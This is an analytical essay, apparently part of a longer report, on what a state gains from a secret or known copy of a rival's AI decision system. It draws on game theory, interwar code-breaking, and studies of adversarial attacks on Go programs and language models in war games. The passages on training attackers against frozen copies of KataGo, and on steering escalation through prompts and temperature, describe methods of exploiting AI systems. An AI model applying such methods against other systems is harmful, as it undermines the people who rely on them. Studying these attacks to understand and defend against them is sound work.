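In the worked example, the service is right 80 percent of the time, and nine states in ten would rather suffer an attack than open their sites. The enemy attacks whenever the service reports a bomb. It also attacks after 37.5 percent of the correct reports of no bomb, because it expects most states that refuse inspection to be building one. The table adds results for two other levels of accuracy, using the same formulas and payoffs.

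| Accuracy of the intelligence | Chance that the state builds a bomb | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 78% |
| 80% | 74% | 73% |
| 95% | 6% | 9% |

Good intelligence nearly eliminates both the bomb and the attack, because a state that expects its enemy to find a bomb rarely builds one. Both sides gain, and Jelnov and colleagues point out that the suspected state would even benefit from leaking accurate information to its enemy. This is the best formal support for the idea that a state can be safer when its enemy can read it, but the result depends on the state knowing that its enemy is watching.

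Moderately good intelligence can be worse than poor intelligence at preventing a state from building the bomb. As accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent, the state's enemy trusts reports of "no bomb" more, so it is less likely to attack when a bomb goes undetected. The state therefore builds more often. With these payoffs, the benefits for non-proliferation appear only when accuracy passes about 86 percent.

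The result also depends on what the enemy wants. Jelnov and colleagues contrast their model with Baliga and Sjöström's 2008 model, in which some strong states would attack an unarmed rival but leave an armed one alone. In that model, a state without a bomb can protect itself by leaving its enemy unsure whether it has one, and more ambiguity makes the state less likely to build one. A copy of the state's decision system that exposed the bluff would invite an attack or push the state into building a bomb.

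Iraq in 2003 has features of both models. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction but did not fully cooperate with inspectors, possibly because he wanted Iran and his own army to think he had them. With an accurate copy of his decision system, Washington could have learned that he had none without Iran finding out. Whether that would have stopped the invasion depends on how far the weapons were the real reason for it, and the model assumes that they were.

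A simulator could also predict what a rival will do without knowing what it wants. *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, considers a state that refuses inspection because it hopes to provoke an attack and win support at home and abroad. A copy might correctly predict the refusal, but the simulator could still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, by Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019), the suspected state has a technology for disrupting the enemy's intelligence, and only the enemy knows how precise that intelligence is. This is closer to real espionage, in which the watched side usually tampers with the evidence.

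### Reading Japan's instructions in 1921

Diplomats have sometimes had the kind of knowledge about a rival that a copy of its decision system could provide. In November 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan began negotiating limits on their battleships in Washington. Japanese naval planners wanted a battle fleet at least 70 percent as strong as the American one, while American planners insisted on 60 percent, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Herbert Yardley's small American code-breaking office in New York was reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation.

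On 2 December the office decoded a telegram that Tokyo had sent four days earlier. It told the delegation to avoid a clash with Britain and America and authorised it to accept 60 percent if pressed. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later. Herbert O. Yardley, a keen poker player, later said that stud poker was "not a very difficult game after you see your opponent's hole card". *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* gives this account of the negotiations, but warns at the start that the story may be only 80 percent true.

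The episode seems to fit the top row of the bargaining table, since war was not close and the intelligence helped one side get better terms. But historians doubt that it helped much. In *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, Ferris (2016) notes that Britain and the United States both demanded the lower ratio from strong positions and that the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit. In *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, Markle (1985) concludes that Hughes used the telegrams mainly to confirm a plan he had made before the conference. Still, Hughes must have found it easier to hold out for 60 percent once he knew Japan was unlikely to walk away.

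Japan did not do badly either. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents* describes how its chief delegate, Tomosaburo Kato, accepted the ratio in principle and then secured a ban on new or improved naval bases and fortresses on Pacific islands. Ferris argues that Japan came out ahead of both rivals in naval terms, since it scrapped far fewer ships and would have fallen further behind in an unlimited race. Hughes knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept, but the talks also covered other issues, such as the island fortifications.

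He also had an easier task than a simulator would, because the telegram contained Tokyo's instruction for that negotiation. A simulator would have had to predict the instruction before Tokyo wrote it. Even real messages don't always reveal what matters. Moriyama, in a paper from a Japanese defence institute, compares the American success in 1922 with the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, which American code-breaking failed to prevent.

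Britain made better use of its intercepts at the London Naval Conference of 1930, where its code-breakers could read every delegation's messages. By Ferris's account, the British negotiator Robert Craigie knew the limits of both Japan and the United States and used them to find a compromise both could accept. The Americans could have eighteen heavy cruisers to Japan's twelve but would delay starting three of them until the treaty was about to expire, so Japan would accept a lower ratio on paper but have almost 70 percent in practice. Britain used its knowledge this way partly because it wanted an agreement more than it wanted to press Japan for concessions.

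The same conference shows how misleading a red line can be. In a message to its delegates on 8 February, the naval ministry in Tokyo insisted on a full 70 percent, even if that wrecked the talks. The British took more than a month to decode it. Ferris thinks they might have changed their approach if they had read it sooner. A perfect copy of the Japanese navy's decision system would have predicted a refusal, but the ministry did not speak for the whole government, and Japan signed the treaty that April.

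## What can a state do with a copy its rival does not know about?

A state with a secret copy of its rival's decision system can study it for as long as it likes, and the rival can't plan for a copy it doesn't know about. If the rival found out, it could win a game of Chicken by building a system that never yields. The American code-breakers who read Tokyo's telegrams in 1921 similarly kept quiet because Japan could have changed its codes if it had known.

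### The small games with a secret copy

In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, a state stands firm half the time when its rival has to guess its choice. Suppose the rival secretly uses a simulation to learn the state's exact choice before each encounter. When the state is about to yield, the rival stands firm and gets 4, while the state gets 2. When the state is about to stand firm, the rival yields and gets 2, while the state gets 4. Each case occurs half the time, so both sides average 3 and never collide.

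| | Simulator's average | Simulated side's average | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 2.5 | 2.5 | One in four |
| Secret copy | 3 | 3 | None |
| Known copy that the simulator always runs | 2 | 4 | None |

Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, study a player who can buy imperfect information about an opponent's plans. Xiaoming Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, describes the two opposing effects they found. The direct effect is that the spy knows more, and the indirect effect is that an opponent who knows about the spying can commit to a plan and gain the first-mover advantage. In the table, the direct effect raises the simulator's payoff from 2.5 to 3, and the indirect effect then lowers it to 2. A secret copy has only the direct effect, so the simulator's payoff stays at 3.

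A 2014 model of business espionage by Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano, which Wang also summarises, shows a similar pattern. A monopolist can expand its production capacity to keep a competitor that is spying on it out of the market. If both firms know how accurate the spying is, the monopolist benefits, and benefits more as accuracy rises. If only the spy knows, greater accuracy helps the spy.

In Chicken, a secret copy can help or hurt the simulated side, depending on how often that side stands firm. If both sides stand firm with probability q, the simulated side averages 3 − q without a copy and 2(1 − q) + 4q = 2 + 2q with a secret one, so it gains only if q is above one third. When a collision is worth −97 instead of 1, each side stands firm only one time in a hundred. The secret copy then raises the simulator's average from 2.99 to 3.98 and cuts the other side's to 2.02. It also eliminates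 collisions, which happened only once in ten thousand encounters without it. Between nuclear powers, a secret copy would therefore mostly win concessions from the simulated side and would only slightly reduce the risk of war.

All of this requires a simulation that predicts the rival's exact choice. If a state learns only that its rival stands firm half the time, as it already expected, it still does equally well on average by yielding or standing firm.

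In the stand-down game, a secret copy can help both sides, though less than a known one. If the simulated side intends to reciprocate four times in five, as in the most trusting of the ordinary equilibria, a simulator with a secret copy relies on it in exactly those cases, and each side averages 20. With a known copy, each could average close to 25.

In the guessing game, an attacker with a secret copy wins every time, just as it would with a known copy, but the defender may eventually suspect that the copy exists. An attacker who was only guessing would win ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries, so an unbroken run of wins soon reveals the simulation.

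### Searching for a best response offline

The best response is easy to find in a table with four cells, but a real contest is a long sequence of moves with far too many combinations to list, so the simulator has to search. In general terms, it runs simulated contests between the copy and a second program. The second program tries different moves and adjusts itself to repeat those that led to good outcomes. After enough rounds, it has learned a strategy suited to this one opponent.

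The search is easier than learning to play well against everyone, because the opponent doesn't change. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests an AI at the bluffing game Liar's Poker, explains that a fixed opponent turns a contest between several players into a problem with one decision-maker in a stable environment. A small neural network is enough to solve it. Researchers routinely run such searches to measure a system's *exploitability*, which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines for zero-sum games as the amount a best-responding opponent wins beyond what it would get in equilibrium. In the guessing game, a defender that guards the north seven times in ten has an exploitability of 0.4, and one that tosses a fair coin has zero.

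A state with a secret copy of its rival's decision system can search for weak points by practicing against the copy offline, without the rival learning anything. Before such copies existed, the state had to probe the rival's actual forces, and the rival could learn from every probe.

### How trained opponents beat superhuman Go programs

The best-known demonstration comes from the board game Go. In 2022, the strongest program anyone could download was KataGo, which played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to the network's weights. A state that had stolen a model would have at least that much access.

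A program trained to beat KataGo, a Go program, won 97 percent of 1,000 games against it when KataGo was playing at a superhuman setting. Letting KataGo examine more positions before each move helped it only somewhat. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

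Amateurs easily beat the attacking program, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to detect was in danger. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. If a military model failed in this way, its confidence estimates would give its owner no warning.

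An attack trained on one program worked much less well on others. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are surprising for a player that loses to amateurs, but too low to base a military plan on. The idea behind the attack transferred better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. Other people later used it against several other programs. A state that has only a surrogate of its rival's model may likewise learn a general weakness in that model, even if the exact moves fail.

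KataGo's developers soon added positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023. After further training, the attacker won 47 percent of its games against the same version at a stronger setting. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of defence and trained new attackers against each.

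| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The two attackers that faced the nine-round defence were different programs, and the one that won 81 percent of its games won only 4 percent once the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. So the defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took relatively little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But the defender did not know what the next attack would be.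 A state that secretly finds a weakness in its copy of a rival's system therefore has something valuable, but exploiting the weakness once may destroy most of its value.

These programs are now several years old, but in December 2025 *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still called KataGo a state-of-the-art program and listed these attacks among its imperfections. Newer methods can also find weaknesses faster. MADRID, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for situations that a system handles badly and does not require training an attacker.

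Language models are closer to what a naval staff would use. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models by trial and error on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and on games about dividing goods. The trained models became greedy and learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, which cooperated too readily at a low reasoning setting. The researchers note that developers usually train such systems as if no other agents existed, which may leave them more exposed. In experiments reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attackers had more success against a system that had trained alone than against almost all of those that had trained against opponents.

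Simulating a rival in a crisis would still be harder than simulating an opponent in Go, where the rules are fixed, every game has a winner, and the attacker can play as many games as its computers allow. A state would also have to model the rival's officers and the course of the fighting, and its search will exploit errors in the state's own model of the world as readily as weaknesses in the rival's system. The state would probably find ways to change that system's advice long before it found a reliable way to win a war.

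### Why a listening spy bides its time

The tennis player Andre Agassi discovered that his rival Boris Becker gave away the direction of his serve by where he put his tongue. Agassi said that returning the serve was easier than hiding what he knew. He ignored the clue most of the time and used it on the points that could decide the match.

In *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model this problem as a game between a Spy and a Target. In each round, the Target faces one of two equally likely situations, 0 or 1, and learns which. For example, it might be about to sail from the northern port or the southern one. It then issues orders that either match the true situation or mislead. The Spy can read these orders either in every round or in none, and the Target doesn't know which. The Spy then picks a number from 0 to 1. Choosing 0 or 1 means acting boldly on that situation,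 and choosing ½ means hedging, as a Spy that can't read the orders always does.

The Spy's payoff is minus the square of the distance between its number and the truth. It gets 0 if it is exactly right, -1 if it is exactly wrong and -0.25 if it hedges by choosing the midpoint. The Target wants the Spy to be wrong, so its payoff is minus the square of the distance between the Spy's number and the opposite of the truth. Misleading orders reduce the Target's payoff by a further c because they disrupt its own forces. The examples below use c = 0.2.

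Suppose the Target is certain that the Spy is listening. If the Target's orders are honest with probability μ, the Spy does best by choosing a number that matches those odds. Honest orders bring the Target −μ², and misleading ones bring it −(1 − μ)² − c, with c = 0.2. The Target mixes the two only if they are equally good, which requires μ = (1 + c)/2 = 0.6. It therefore misleads 40 percent of the time, and the Spy averages −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24 per round.

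With an exposed source, the Spy does barely better than the -0.25 it would get with no source, and much worse than the 0 it gets against a Target that is always honest. The Target loses more than the Spy gains, averaging -0.36 per round instead of -0.25, mostly because its misleading orders hamper its own play.

A secret source is therefore worth 0.25 the first time the Spy uses it fully and 0.01 in each round after that. The Spy would have to listen to a wary Target for 25 rounds to gain as much as it does from using the source fully once against an honest one. If each round counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, all the later rounds together add only 0.09.

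This gives a listening Spy a reason to wait. Each round the Spy hedges, the Target becomes less suspicious and gives more honest orders, so a later strike is worth more. But the Spy can't always wait, because a Target that expected this would be completely honest, and the Spy would then want to strike at once. In equilibrium, the Spy strikes at random. The table applies the formulas of Bils and colleagues to a Target that starts with a 50 percent suspicion, again with each round counting for 90 percent of the one before.

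| Round, if the Spy has hedged so far | Target's suspicion | Honest orders | Chance that a listening Spy strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 93% | 46% |
| 2 | 35% | 96% | 62% |
| 3 | 17% | 100% | 100% |

About one in five listening Spies is still waiting when the third round begins. Two quiet rounds are evidence that nobody is listening, so the Target's suspicion has fallen below c and it is now completely honest. A Spy that has waited this long therefore has its best opportunity, because it can strike with perfect information.

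In the model, any bold move proves the Spy is listening, because a Spy that can't listen never makes one. Bils and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often untrue, as when the Allies broke Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and they plan to relax it. How much a move reveals depends on what a state that wasn't listening might have done anyway. A blockading fleet that stops every tanker but stays away from warships could simply be cautious, but an attack on a submarine in empty ocean would be much harder to explain as luck.

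Some uses of a secret copy don't reveal that it exists. If the copy shows that the rival isn't planning an attack, the state can keep its own forces at rest, which looks the same as ordinary restraint. It can use the copy for reassurance in this way for years, but it may be able to use it for a surprise attack only once.

### Saving the copy for the highest stakes

Every round in this model is worth the same, so a third quiet round would convince the Target that nobody is listening. Real disputes vary widely in importance. Natalie Lee's 2023 paper *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains*, as Wang describes it, considers a two-stage game in which a player may secretly see an opponent's choice. An informed player uses the information immediately if the first stage is worth a lot, but pretends to know nothing and waits for the second if the first is worth little.

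Suppose a secret copy would gain its holder 1 in an ordinary dispute and 100 in a war, and using it once would reveal it. Even if the chance of war before the copy goes out of date is only 5 percent, saving it for a war is worth 5 on average, compared with 1 for using it now. The holder therefore acts in ordinary disputes as it would without a copy. A rival that initially put the chance of a copy at 20 percent should still put it at 20 percent after ten years without a war, because it would have seen the same behavior either way.

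Occasional wins wouldn't necessarily give the copy away either. In Wang's model, an informed player guesses an opponent's choices, and the opponent ends the game if it expects too many correct guesses. A patient player misses on purpose often enough to keep the game going forever. If the opponent tolerates a success rate of one in two, the informed player succeeds no more often in the long run than someone tossing a coin, but it could choose which contests to win. Suppose the two sides play ten guessing games, nine with stakes of 1 and one with stakes of 100. If the informed player wins the big one and four of the others, its record of five wins in ten looks like chance, but its total payoff is 100 + 4 − 5 = 99. Wang admits that the opponent in this model is too simple, since a real one might notice the pattern of wins as well as their number.

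The worst feature of a secret copy for strategic stability is that its holder has the strongest reason to use it at the start of a war, when surprise matters most. The rival may also be at its most trusting after a long calm. The copy could make a first strike more attractive without producing any of the visible signs, such as new missiles or forces on alert, that usually warn a rival that the balance has changed.

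A state that waits also risks its copy going out of date. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that the rival replaces its model, a copy has only a 28 percent chance of still matching that model after a year. A government that expects a confrontation sooner or later may therefore prefer to have it while the copy still works. If it learns that the rival is about to install a new model, it could decide to act that month.

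The simulated side can also enter a fight without knowing how bad its chances are. In Kuhle (2024), *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, two commanders each prepare one of two moves and receive a clue about what the other is preparing. Either can then withdraw and start again. If both have perfect information, they never fight, because one of them always sees that it would lose. Suppose instead that one commander secretly has perfect information, while the other's scouts are right two times in three. If the second commander simply trusts its scouts, it expects to win two battles out of three, but it loses every battle because the first commander fights only when it is sure to win.

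In Kuhle's game, fighting also becomes more common if one side can force a battle. When each side's scouts are right two times in three, a battle takes place in 22 percent of rounds if both commanders have to accept it, and in 50 percent if one of them can impose it. A blockading fleet has some of this power because it chooses when to stop a tanker, and a secret copy of the rival's decision system would let its commanders judge when to do so.

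### When a possible leak encourages cooperation

The Spy and the Target have almost completely opposed interests. States that also share some interests might respond to the risk of espionage by cooperating more. Matsui (1988), in *Information leakage forces cooperation*, studied repeated games in which one player's whole strategy has a small chance of leaking to the other before play begins. The players know about this chance when they choose their strategies, and it pushes them towards outcomes that are good for both.

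Suppose two states in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always defect, and each gets 1 per round. One of them secretly adds an exception to its strategy. If its rival cooperates in the first round, the state will cooperate from the second round on, for as long as the rival does too. If the strategy doesn't leak, the rival defects as usual and the exception has no effect. If it leaks, the rival can cooperate in the first round, getting 0 instead of 1, and then both states get 3 in every later round. The state that added the exception also gets 4 in the first round. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance of a leak makes the exception worth adding, so permanent defection is no longer stable.

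This argument applies even if neither state knows whether a copy has leaked, but only over a long series of encounters in which a state can recover from an early loss. A state can give up a round of trade talks to test whether its rival's system contains a peaceful exception. It can hardly leave its missiles off alert to run the same test if being wrong once could be fatal.

Piche and colleagues found something similar when they trained a language model to cooperate but punish greed. They then froze it and trained a second model against it, much as a state could do with a stolen copy of its rival's system. The second model didn't find a way to exploit the first and learned to cooperate instead. A state that suspects a leak but can't confirm it could therefore still protect itself in this kind of dispute by building a system to which its rival's best response is to keep the peace, though this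 wouldn't help it hide its submarines.

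## How accurate does the copy have to be?

Most of the arguments so far rely on the copy always being right. A real copy would sometimes mispredict the rival's choice, and both sides would have to allow for that. In some games, a copy slightly better than a coin toss is enough to change what the simulated side does, while in others a copy that is right nine times in ten can do its owner more harm than good.

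### The accuracy that changes a rival's choice

Brams and Kilgour consider a predictor who foresees the other side's choice correctly with probability p and always acts on the prediction. The other side knows p but not the prediction itself, and picks whichever choice pays it more on average. In their version of the Cuban missile crisis, with the United States predicting, the Soviet Union faces these payoffs:

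| Soviet choice | Americans predict correctly | Americans predict wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw missiles | 3 (blockade) | 2 (air strike) |
| Keep missiles | 1 (air strike) | 4 (blockade) |

Withdrawing gives the Soviets an average payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, and keeping the missiles gives them p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Withdrawing is better when 2 + p is greater than 4 − 3p, which is true whenever p is above one half, so the American prediction only has to be more accurate than a coin toss.

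The same steps give a general rule. Let T be what the simulated side gains by breaking faith when the prediction is wrong, and H what it loses by breaking faith when the prediction is right. Then:

accuracy needed = T / (T + H)

In the Cuban game, T is 4 − 2 = 2 and H is 3 − 1 = 2, which gives 50 percent. That figure depends on treating the ranks 1 to 4 as payoffs. In another game where the predicted side has the same payoffs, Brams and Kilgour raise its best payoff from 4 to 9 and leave the others unchanged. T becomes 7, and the accuracy needed rises to 7/9, or 78 percent. A Soviet leadership that wanted missiles in Cuba that badly would have kept them there even if the Americans predicted its choice correctly three times in four.

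### Cuba and Iran as prediction games

There are 57 games in which two players have two choices each, rank the four outcomes without ties and can't both have their favourite. Brams and Kilgour find that in eight of them, accurate enough predictions lead to an outcome that each side ranks first or second but that would otherwise be unstable. Five of the eight are like the Cuban game, where no pair of fixed choices is stable. In these, a predictor has to be right more than 50 percent of the time if the ranks are treated as payoffs. In the other three, the predicted side does better by not cooperating, whatever its rival does, and the only equilibrium leaves both sides worse off than another outcome would. The predictor then has to be right more than 75 percent of the time.

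Their model of Iran and Israel belongs with those three. Iran's payoff is 4 if it builds a bomb and isn't attacked, 3 if it doesn't build and isn't attacked, 2 if it builds and is attacked, and 1 if it doesn't build and is attacked. Suppose Israel predicts Iran's choice correctly with probability p and attacks only when it predicts a bomb. Iran's expected payoff is then 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p if it doesn't build and 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p if it does, so it refrains from building only if p is above three quarters.

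From 2012, Israel threatened to attack Iran's nuclear sites before Iran could make them impregnable, but it had not attacked by July 2015, when Iran agreed to inspections. Brams and Kilgour suggest that Israel had good intelligence on the programme and that Iran knew this. They offer no evidence of how accurate Israel's predictions were and concede that sanctions seem to have been a major factor. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and has since fought a war against Iran, and worse intelligence seems unlikely to explain either event.

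Their reading of 1962 is also open to doubt. They believe President Kennedy chose the blockade after predicting, "or at least hoping", that it would make the Soviets withdraw. At the height of the crisis, Kennedy put the chance of war between one-third and one-half, which sounds more like hope than prediction. The Soviet leaders could also see the blockade before they decided, so they didn't have to guess what Kennedy had predicted. Both disputes fit the model, but they would fit just as well if prediction had played little part.

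### When the simulator should ignore its copy

Chicken is not one of the eight games, because a simulator that expects its rival to yield would rather stand firm than compromise. Suppose the rival always stands firm, and the simulator trusts a copy that is right 90 percent of the time. The simulator yields and gets 2 when the copy is right, but stands firm and collides with its rival when the copy is wrong. If a collision is worth 1, the simulator averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, less than the 2 it would get by ignoring the copy and always yielding. If a collision is worth −97, the average falls to −7.9.

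The simulator is wrong to treat every prediction as 90 percent reliable, because every prediction of yielding is false against a side that never yields. The simulator needs to know how often its rival stands firm after the copy predicts that it will yield. If a collision is worth 1, the simulator does better by standing firm as long as this happens less than half the time, but if a collision is worth −97, it has to happen less than one time in a hundred.

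An inaccurate copy also takes away the simulated side's advantage in Chicken. If a collision is worth −97 and the simulator acts on a copy that is right 90 percent of the time, a stubborn system averages 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 97 = −6.1, while a yielding one averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. A government does better with the stubborn system only when the copy is right more than 98 percent of the time. At that accuracy, if the simulator acts on every prediction, the two sides collide in about one crisis in fifty, compared with one in ten thousand when both have to guess.

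The table applies the same calculation to the other games.

| Game | What an accurate enough copy leads the simulated side to do | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban crisis, ranks as payoffs | Withdraw the missiles | 50% |
| Cuban crisis, best outcome worth 9 | Withdraw the missiles | 78% |
| Iran and Israel | Not build a bomb | 75% |
| Stand-down game | Reciprocate | 86% |
| Stand-down game, exploiting worth 1,000 | Reciprocate | 98% |
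| Chicken, collision worth 1 | Stand firm | 50% |
| Chicken, collision worth −97 | Stand firm | 98% |

The guessing game has no such threshold. An attacker who follows a copy that is right with probability p has an average payoff of 2p − 1, so even a copy that is right 60 percent of the time raises the average from zero to 0.2. A copy can therefore help a state pick targets even when it is far too inaccurate to support trust.

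### Does noise destroy commitment?

Brams and Kilgour assume that the predictor acts on every prediction, even those it has good reason to doubt. Bagwell's 1995 result shows what can go wrong without that assumption. Suppose the copy in the stand-down game is right 90 percent of the time, and the simulator is certain that the other side has built an honest system. If the copy then predicts exploitation, the simulator concludes that the copy is wrong and relies on the other side anyway. But if the simulator dismisses every warning, the other side can exploit it freely. Honesty therefore can't last if both sides make fixed choices, even if the copy is right 99.9 percent of the time.

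One reply is that the players can randomise. As when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff, occasional exploitation by the simulated side gives the simulator a reason to heed the copy's warnings. If simulating does not reduce the payoff and the copy is right 90 percent of the time, the stand-down game has an equilibrium in which the simulated side exploits 2.7 percent of the time and the simulator heeds about 94 percent of warnings. The simulator's average payoff is then 21.6 and the simulated side's is 22.6, a little less than the 25 each could get with a perfect copy and far more than the zero each gets without a copy. This equilibrium disappears if accuracy falls below 86 percent.

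Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, find much of this debate technical and often tied to particular models. They offer the simpler reply that Bagwell's result requires the second player to be completely certain what the first has done before looking. If the second player has any doubt about the first's rationality, preferences or beliefs, looking has some value, and so the first player's commitment can too. This seems right for states, since an intelligence service is unlikely to be so sure of a rival's good intentions that it would ignore a warning from a copy of the rival's model.

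Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also consider a first player that doesn't know whether the other can see its choice. In their example, two firms decide how much to produce, and the firm that chooses first can gain by visibly committing to a larger amount. It does so if there is at least a three-in-four chance that the other firm is watching. If the chance is two in three or less, it acts as though nobody were watching. Between those thresholds, there is no equilibrium in which both firms make fixed choices. A government that faintly suspects a leak might design its system as if there had been none.

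### Where the errors come from

A state that has the exact weights of a rival's model still has to reproduce the model's instructions and inputs, keep up with its updates, and allow for randomness in its answers. It also has to guess how the rival's officers will act on those answers.

Small changes to a model's instructions can greatly change its behavior. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a war game in which a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The original instructions were about 1,800 words long, and the researchers added fewer than 50. An addition that told the model to think about ways to de-escalate cut the average score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. An addition about balancing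 objectives against the risk of provoking others cut it by 28 percent, and a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent.

Elbaum and Panter welcome this result because it means that users can restrain a model without technical training. But it is a problem for a thief who has the weights and not the instructions. Elbaum and Panter tested one model, with ten runs of each version, and chose it partly because its developer had done less to train it against harmful answers. A larger model might be harder to sway, but the thief would not know by how much.

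A decision system's inputs are harder to steal than its instructions because the inputs change by the hour. The side running the simulation also has to guess what its rival knows about the rival's own forces. In 1962, American intelligence badly undercounted the Soviet troops in Cuba, so an American simulation of the Soviet command would have started with far too few troops there.

When the original system is updated, a stolen copy becomes inaccurate without warning to the thief. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains, developers freeze a language model's weights before release, so the model learns nothing from its users. But developers disclose little about how often they replace versions. A military system that kept learning while in service would be worse for the thief, since it would drift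 further from the stolen copy every day.

A language model's output varies because the model draws each word at random from a set of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. In Elbaum and Panter's war game, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero cut the average escalation score by 48 percent and narrowed the range of scores from roughly 1–12 to 1–5. An analyst who ran a stolen model at the wrong temperature would misjudge both what it usually recommends and how much its recommendations vary.

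Suppose a copy matches the fielded model 95 percent of the time when both get the same inputs, analysts get the inputs right 90 percent of the time, and officers follow the model's advice 80 percent of the time. If a correct prediction needs all three, the simulation is right about 68 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8). None of the three rates is especially low, but 68 percent is too low for every game in the table except the two that need only 50 percent.

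Errors also build up over a long crisis. If a simulation predicts each move with 95 percent accuracy and its errors are independent, it has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all of the next ten moves right. At 90 percent accuracy, the chance falls to about 35 percent. A simulator can limit the damage by running the copy again after each real move, so the problem is worst for plans that a state must settle in advance, such as a first strike. An attacker that must locate ten submarines, with 95 percent accuracy for each, has about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one. The rival may then still be able to retaliate, even if the copy is good enough to win most rounds of the guessing game.

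### How consistent are language models in a crisis?

The best measurements of randomness come from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They ran each prompt five times on eight models from American and Chinese developers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

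A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent at 72 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least at 25 percent. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, though the nuclear option was nearly always a threat. Jensen and colleagues also cite Shrivastava and others, who found that merely rerunning a crisis simulation could change a model's decisions.

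These results compare each model only with itself, so they limit how accurately even a perfect copy could predict the original. Suppose a model recommends a blockade in four runs out of five and a missile strike in the fifth. One run of the copy will match one run of the original 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An analyst who runs the copy many times and always predicts the most common answer will be right 80 percent of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible.

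This probably overstates the problem for a fielded system. The researchers ran every model at a temperature of 1 and shuffled the order of the options each time, while a military could lower the temperature to get steadier advice. Many of the disagreements were also mild. On 53 percent of the escalation prompts, all of a model's answers stayed within the same broad category of no escalation, conventional force or nuclear force. Randomness also matters much less if the simulating side only needs the odds of each answer, which it can estimate by running the copy thousands of times.

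The wording and setting of a question can shift those odds. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points but had no significant effect on five of the other models. Language may matter too. Jensen and colleagues mention a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An analyst who translated a rival's prompts could therefore get a different answer from the one the rival's staff would see.

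The benchmark is more discouraging for a state that has only a surrogate. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs among the eight models differed significantly. ERNIE and GLM are both from China, but ERNIE chose nuclear options 8 percent of the time and GLM chose them 23 percent of the time, so picking a surrogate by nationality would not have worked. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should pursue its own nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was against it. Any model could have stood in for any other on that question, but a state would have little need for a surrogate when nearly all the models' answers are the same.

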